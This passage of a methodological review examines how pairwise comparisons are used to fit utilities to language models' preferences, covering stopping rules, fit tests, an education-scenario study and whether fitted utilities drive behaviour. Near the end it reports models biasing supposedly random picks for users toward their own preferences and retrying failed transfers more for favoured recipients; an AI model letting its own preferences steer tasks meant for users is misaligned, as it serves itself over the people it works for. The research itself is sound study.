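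Another option is to drop SSR as the stopping rule. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, stop when the standard error falls to 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30. A stretched scale can't satisfy this rule early, because a wider spread of estimates doesn't lower the standard error. However, the rule requires many comparisons. A Bradley–Terry comparison contributes at most 0.25 units of information, so an error of 0.40 takes at least 25 comparisons per essay and an error of 0.30 at least 45. Random judgements would also eventually satisfy the rule. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) recommends measures based on the uncertainty of the ranks, which are closer to what users of a ranking need.

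*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) suggests 41 comparisons per item for random pairing, based on simulations with 20 to 100 items. That is about three times as many as each GCSE essay received from either panel.

Split-half checks do not rely on the estimated spread. Kinnear, Jones and Davies list split-half reliability and SSR as the two widely used measures in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. For adaptive judging, the safest split-half check gives each panel its own session with its own random first round. An essay that rises by luck in one session is then no more likely to rise in the other. Splitting the judges of a single session afterwards is a weaker check because the two halves are not independent.

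### What carries over to other adaptive designs

Any design that chooses pairs from earlier results can stretch the scale, which directly affects stopping rules based on estimated error. Suppose the true gap between two items is half a standard error and adaptive pairing triples the estimated gap. The calculated chance that their order is wrong then drops from 31% to 7%. A uniform stretch doesn't change the rank correlation between successive fits, but that correlation stays high if few later pairs could correct an early mistake.

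Starting with random pairs offers limited protection against exaggerated spread. The algorithm for the GCSE essays moved gradually from random pairs to close ones, and its estimates were still spread three times too widely. Mazeika and colleagues also start with random pairs, two per item, but then choose pairs less strictly than Pollitt, drawing at random from the closest tenth of all pairs instead of matching nearest neighbours. This should reduce the exaggeration, but by how much depends on the data.

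Repeated choices by a single chooser make a bigger difference. In an essay session, a single judgement decides each first-round pairing, so one of two equal essays always starts with a win. With twenty independent answers per pair, two equal items split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, and luck rarely puts an item far from its true place. Repetition doesn't give this protection if the answers are not independent. If some quirk of a pair makes the chooser give the same answer twenty times, those answers count as only one result, as in the essay session.

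A single chooser also can't be divided into two panels, so the nearest equivalent is a second collection with its own random starting pairs.

Researchers can test their own design as Bramley and Wheadon did, by replacing the answers with coin flips and running the same pairing algorithm and fit. They can then compute the statistic they plan to use to decide when to stop collecting, and check whether it passes the threshold. Held-out accuracy, which Mazeika and colleagues reported for their simulated coin-flipper, can't replace this test. It depends only on which item in a pair has the higher utility, so it stays near 50% for random answers however widely the utilities are spread.

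## Checks after convergence: does the model fit, and do the utilities predict behaviour?

Two independent sets of comparisons can produce the same ranking even if that ranking describes the choices badly. The software returns one utility per item whether or not a single number per item can account for the answers. Even utilities that fit the answers well may fail to predict how the model behaves when it isn't asked to choose between two options.

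### All pairs of 144 education scenarios

Most studies compare too few pairs to examine the fit closely. *How AI Systems Think About Education* is an exception, because GPT-5.1 compared every pair of 144 scenarios describing how an AI might teach. The scenarios come from 48 principles that education experts drew up and 23 experts rated for importance. Each principle has a scenario that follows it, a neutral one and one that goes against it. For example, in one scenario the AI shows several examples and asks the learner to find the pattern, and in its counterpart the AI explains the complete rule before any practice. For each of the 10,296 pairs, the model was asked in German which state it would prefer, ten times in total and five in each order.

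The fitted utilities run from +6.62, for automatically adapting material to a visual impairment, to −9.65, for presenting Western culture as superior. They predict GPT-5.1's choice in 92.8% of pairs (9,554). This is accuracy on the pairs used for fitting, not on held-out pairs, but overfitting should be slight with so many pairs and only 286 unknowns.

The accuracy is still hard to interpret, partly because 1,018 pairs split five to five and have no majority to predict. The utilities get 92.0% of the decided pairs right if the scoring counts every tie as correct, and about 97.5% if it counts half the ties as errors. Many of these ties probably come from the order of the options, because independent answers produce at most about four exact ties for every ten splits of 6–4 or 7–3, and here there were almost nine.

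The design of the scenarios also makes prediction easier. In two thirds of the pairs, the two scenarios are of different kinds, such as one that follows a principle and one that goes against another. A crude ranking could put the scenarios that follow a principle first, then the neutral ones, then the rest, in random order within each group. If GPT-5.1 always preferred the groups in that order, this ranking would score 84%. Accuracy on pairs from the same group would better test how well the utilities order similar scenarios, and anyone can compute it from the published answers.

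A good fit doesn't prevent misreading either. A topic's average win rate, which the study takes as a sign of its priority for GPT-5.1, can mislead because each principle contributes both a scenario that follows it and one that goes against it. A model that cared strongly about a principle would rank the first near the top and the second near the bottom, so the average would stay near 50%. Worldview contains both the third-ranked scenario and the last, and its win rate is exactly 50%. Emotional aspects of learning have the highest average, 60%, although the experts disagreed most about them. A high average may only mean that the bad scenarios on that topic are mild. The gap between a principle's good and bad scenarios would be a better measure of how much it matters to the model.

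### What complete data allow

To look for cycles, the study sampled 10,000 sets of three scenarios and found 22, a rate of 0.22% (95% interval roughly 0.14% to 0.33%). Complete data make sampling unnecessary. In any three scenarios without a cycle, exactly one beats both others, and a scenario with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets of three. The number of cycles is therefore

487,344 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

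where 487,344 is the number of possible sets of three. The formula needs a winner in every pair, so the researcher has to break ties or count the sets that contain one separately.

The sampled rate implies about 1,070 cycles in all, but which scenarios they involve is more informative than how many there are. Cycles scattered among near-ties are probably noise, but if hundreds involve the same scenario, a single utility can't describe how GPT-5.1 treats that scenario.

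Complete data also reveal smaller, systematic errors. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the predicted share from the observed share, then averages the differences over a group of pairs. Pairing each of the 12 scenarios on emotional aspects with each of the 21 on how learning works gives 252 pairs, with 2,520 answers. If the answers are independent, the average difference has a standard error of at most one percentage point, so a consistent error of three points would be detectable. A run that covered 7% of the pairs, as *Utility Engineering* did, would include about 18 pairs from this group, and the standard error could be almost four points.

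A researcher can replay a stopping rule without querying the model again by running the pairing algorithm as usual and looking up the stored answers. With the formula from *Utility Engineering*, a run on 144 scenarios would use about 2,065 pairs, a fifth of the total. The researcher can repeat the replay from hundreds of random starts and record when a threshold such as ρ ≥ 0.99 would have ended each run. Comparing the ranking at that point with the one from all pairs shows how many pairs were still in the wrong order and whether the top ten was right.

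For each pair, the replay can use two of the five answers from each order, and the reference ranking can use the other three, so that the two rankings don't share errors. The results would apply mainly to models as decisive as GPT-5.1, which gave the same answer all ten times in 74% of pairs.

### How a stable ranking can misdescribe the choices

A model that weighs several qualities may not have one utility per item. Take three tasks, where A is a little more interesting than B, and B a little more interesting than C, but A is also a little riskier than B, and B than C. Suppose the model ignores small differences in risk and usually picks the more interesting task, but notices the larger difference between A and C. It might then choose as follows:

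| Pair | Observed share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 58% |
| B over C | 80% | 58% |
| A over C | 40% | 65% |

The predictions use utilities of 0.20 for A, 0 for B and −0.20 for C, which come from a least-squares fit with the variance of the difference set to 1. More answers would make these values more precise without changing them much. The ranking A, B, C would pass any stability rule, even though the model usually chooses C over A.

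Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit in such a case approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Here "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't affect the final answer when the true probabilities fit the model, but otherwise the ranking depends on which pairs the researcher asked about.

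In the example, equal numbers of comparisons give the order A, B, C. If the researcher asks about A and C more than three times as often as about each of the other two pairs, the maximum-likelihood order reverses to C, B, A. Both orders would be stable, even though the model's preferences were the same. An active learning algorithm samples near-ties more often than a random design does, so the two methods can produce different rankings when the choices don't fit the Thurstonian model. Collecting some random pairs and comparing the rankings from both sets would show whether this has happened.

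Pukdee and colleagues also ran simulations with choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model and choices that didn't, set up so that both had the same closest scores:

| | Error in scores, 128 comparisons | Error in scores, 131,072 comparisons | Error in choice probabilities, 128 comparisons | Error in choice probabilities, 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fit the model | 0.24 | 0.10 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
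| Choices don't fit | 0.25 | 0.07 | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The scores settled about equally well whether the model was right or wrong, so a researcher who watched only the scores would not have noticed that the predicted probabilities stayed more than twice as far off when the model was wrong.

A mixture of choosers is harder to detect. Suppose a language model answers from a point of view that ranks the options A, B, C 60% of the time, and from one with the reverse ranking 40% of the time. Every pair then splits 60 to 40. The fit predicts 57% for the neighbouring pairs and 63% for A over C, which is only about three points off, but its ranking is the reverse of the one behind 40% of the answers. If the point of view depends on something the researcher can hold fixed, such as the wording or the persona, repeated answers under one condition will agree with each other and differ from those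 under another.

### What pairs cannot show about correlated values

The fits described so far treat the momentary values of two items as independent, but something in the prompt could make all fiction tasks more attractive at once. If the values of two fiction tasks each have a σ of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a utility gap of 0.5 produces an 87% preference. The same gap would produce only 64% if the values were independent, so a fit that assumes independence would overestimate the gap.

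Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices can't determine the correlations. For three or more items, infinitely many combinations of utilities, variances and correlations predict exactly the same pairwise choices, even after the researcher has fixed the zero point and the unit. There are n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 unknowns but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives some idea why.

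Choices among three items contain the information that pairwise choices lack. Suppose two fiction tasks and a mathematics problem have equal utilities and equal variances. Each pair then splits evenly, whatever the correlations. If the model picks its favourite of all three and the values are independent, each task wins a third of the time. If the values of the two fiction tasks have a correlation of 0.9, the mathematics problem wins 45% of the time and each fiction task 27.5%, because the fiction tasks tend to have high values at the same time and so take wins from each other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices determine all the utilities, variances and correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and unit.

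How much three-way choices improve prediction over pairs depends on the data. When the simulated utilities all had an average of zero but were strongly correlated, a model fitted to three-way choices predicted 79% of a simulated person's remaining choices, while one fitted to pairs did no better than chance. On real choices of sushi, jokes and films, three-way data improved the model with correlated utilities by one to five percentage points, which brought it only roughly level with an ordinary logistic model that ignores correlations.

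Three-way choices also require many questions, because every pair of items has to appear in some of them and each question covers only three pairs. A list of 500 outcomes would need at least 41,600 questions to include each pair once, and many more for reliable estimates. A researcher who only wants a ranking doesn't need the correlations, but they are probably necessary for predicting what a model picks from a longer list of options.

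### A formal test of the fit

Makur and Singh test whether any single set of utilities could have produced the data. The hypothesis is that one set of utilities, combined with a choice curve such as the normal or the logistic, gives the correct probability for every compared pair. The alternative is that every set of utilities gives probabilities that differ from the true ones by at least a certain amount on average.

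The test splits the answers to each pair into two halves. The first half is used to fit the utilities, and the second to check the predictions. Simply squaring the difference between the observed and predicted shares would not work, because chance alone makes that difference larger than zero. For a pair with w wins in k answers from the second half and a predicted share F, the test instead computes

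w(w − 1) / (k(k − 1)) + F² − 2F · w/k

On average, this value equals the squared difference between the true probability and the prediction. With a prediction of 60% and five answers, it is 0.16 for five wins, 0 for four and −0.06 for three. If the true rate is 60%, the positive and negative values cancel out over many pairs. The test adds up the values for all pairs and rejects the hypothesis if the sum is too large. Makur and Singh set the limit by simulating 400 data sets from models that satisfy the hypothesis and taking the sum that only 5% of the data sets exceed.

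They applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two chatbots. They started with the five chatbots that had the most comparisons, went up to 21, and repeated the test with many random splits of the data. About 10% of the splits exceeded the limit when there were few chatbots, rising to about 60% with 21. One score per chatbot described a group of about nine well, but not the larger group. Similarly, basketball results fitted the model over short spans of seasons but increasingly did not over longer ones, presumably because teams get better and worse over the years.

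The test needs several answers per pair, so the education data would suit it better than a run that asks most pairs once. For complete data, Makur and Singh's rule of thumb sets the limit at 0.75n/k, where k is the number of answers per pair in each order. If this also holds for 144 scenarios and five answers, the test could detect typical errors of a little over three percentage points. However, their theory excludes nearly certain choices, and GPT-5.1 made many of those, so a limit simulated from the fitted utilities would be safer.

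The test can also reject for reasons that don't affect the ranking. It assumes one curve for all pairs, so it can reject a list whose items have different variances. It treats the two orders of a pair as separate comparisons, so an order effect also counts as misfit. With enough data, it will reject almost any real set of choices. The size of the errors and where they occur then matter more than whether the test rejects.

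### Do preferred outcomes lead to better work?

A fit can pass all these tests and still describe only answers to one type of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* examined whether fitted utilities also predict the quality of a model's writing. It used seven models, among them DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and political policies.

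All 28 rankings had passed the 85% threshold for held-out accuracy. Within a single religion, country or species, the models ranked outcomes almost perfectly by the number saved, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.9998. This confirms that the models processed the numbers and favoured larger ones, but it isn't evidence about harder comparisons, such as saving the same number of lives in two different countries.

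The experiment then offered outcomes as rewards. The prompt described a writing competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts on the same assignment, one with a reward from the top third of its own ranking and one with a reward from the bottom third. The assignments were essays, abstracts of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.

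Three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, judged each pair of texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcome. The majority verdict counted, and ties were left out of the win rates. To check that the method could detect a difference in quality at all, the researchers also ran three comparisons that didn't involve the models' own rankings:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins | 95% interval |
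|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as reward | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit call for maximum effort | No such call | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome as reward | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes, offered as rewards, made no reliable difference to the texts and clearly improved them in none of the 28 combinations of model and assignment. Calls for effort clearly improved the texts in 25 of the 28, so the judges could recognise better work and the models could produce it.

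The result is more precise for the average than for single models. Of the 8,400 pairs of texts, only 3,865 had a winner, about 138 for each combination of model and assignment. After correction for 28 tests, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 63% to count as positive, so the tests could have missed a modest effect in one model. For the average, the upper end of the interval is 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect but not with one close to that of directly asking for effort.

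Several simple explanations for the result fail. If the rewards had been too similar, larger utility gaps should have produced more wins, but the odds of a win rose by only 3% per unit of utility, with an interval from −7% to +14%. Texts written for a preferred reward were no better than texts from a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't change the result. The models solved 57.7% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with a preferred reward, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none.

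A more serious objection is that the model may still like outcomes in the bottom third of the rankings, because utilities have no natural zero. Saving one person is worse than saving a thousand, but both are good, and a model could reasonably do its best for either. Political policies are a fairer test because they include proposals the models seem to oppose, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. Larger utility gaps didn't predict better texts for the policies either.

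Harmful rewards did make the texts worse, so the sponsor affected what the models wrote. But the researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may reflect a trained aversion to helping with harm rather than greater effort for preferred outcomes.

### Artefacts, or preferences that don't motivate

These results may mean that the utilities are artefacts of the question format. A model forced to answer "A" or "B" may answer consistently even if the answer has no bearing on anything else it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* leans towards a version of this view. It concludes that the method does not find desires that motivate behaviour as an animal's would, and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern.

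The other reading is that the preferences are real but don't act as incentives in this setting. A good translator does careful work whether the fee goes to a favourite charity or to an unfamiliar one. Developers train models to write well whatever is at stake, so text quality may be one of the things preferences are least likely to affect. If so, preferences should affect behaviour when the model makes a decision or can choose when to give up.

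In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tried more times for recipients whose funding they had separately rated as more desirable, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory, and with only about fifteen recipients, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from about zero to 0.8. The experiment also used ratings, not fitted utilities.

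In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to pick one of two leisure activities at random for a group of friends. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models favoured activities that the same model had rated highly in a separate conversation. For most of the biased models, the model's own preferences explained the picks better than its ratings of what would be good for the users. If these preferences were purely an artefact of forced choice, they should not carry over from a rating to a task in which the model is told to have no preference.

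In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which the researchers interpret as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. However, models also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resemble what they write freely, so some choices may reflect which text a model is most likely to produce rather than a liking for the work. Greater coherence in more capable models is compatible with both explanations.

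Utilities fitted to a model's answers may also predict some kinds of decision better than others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, where no later moves could complicate the decision. The most consistent mismatch between prediction and play concerned the model's own payoff. Mismatches for the partner's payoff and for the environment varied with the game and the model.

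The evidence is better explained by preferences that affect some decisions than by a pure artefact, but nobody has yet shown that the utilities in the writing experiment reflect such preferences. A direct test would repeat the bitcoin experiment with the outcomes from the writing experiment. If models made more attempts for outcomes with higher fitted utility, the format alone could not explain the rankings. If the number of attempts were unrelated to utility, the case for an artefact would be much stronger, because training for good writing does not determine in advance when a model gives up.
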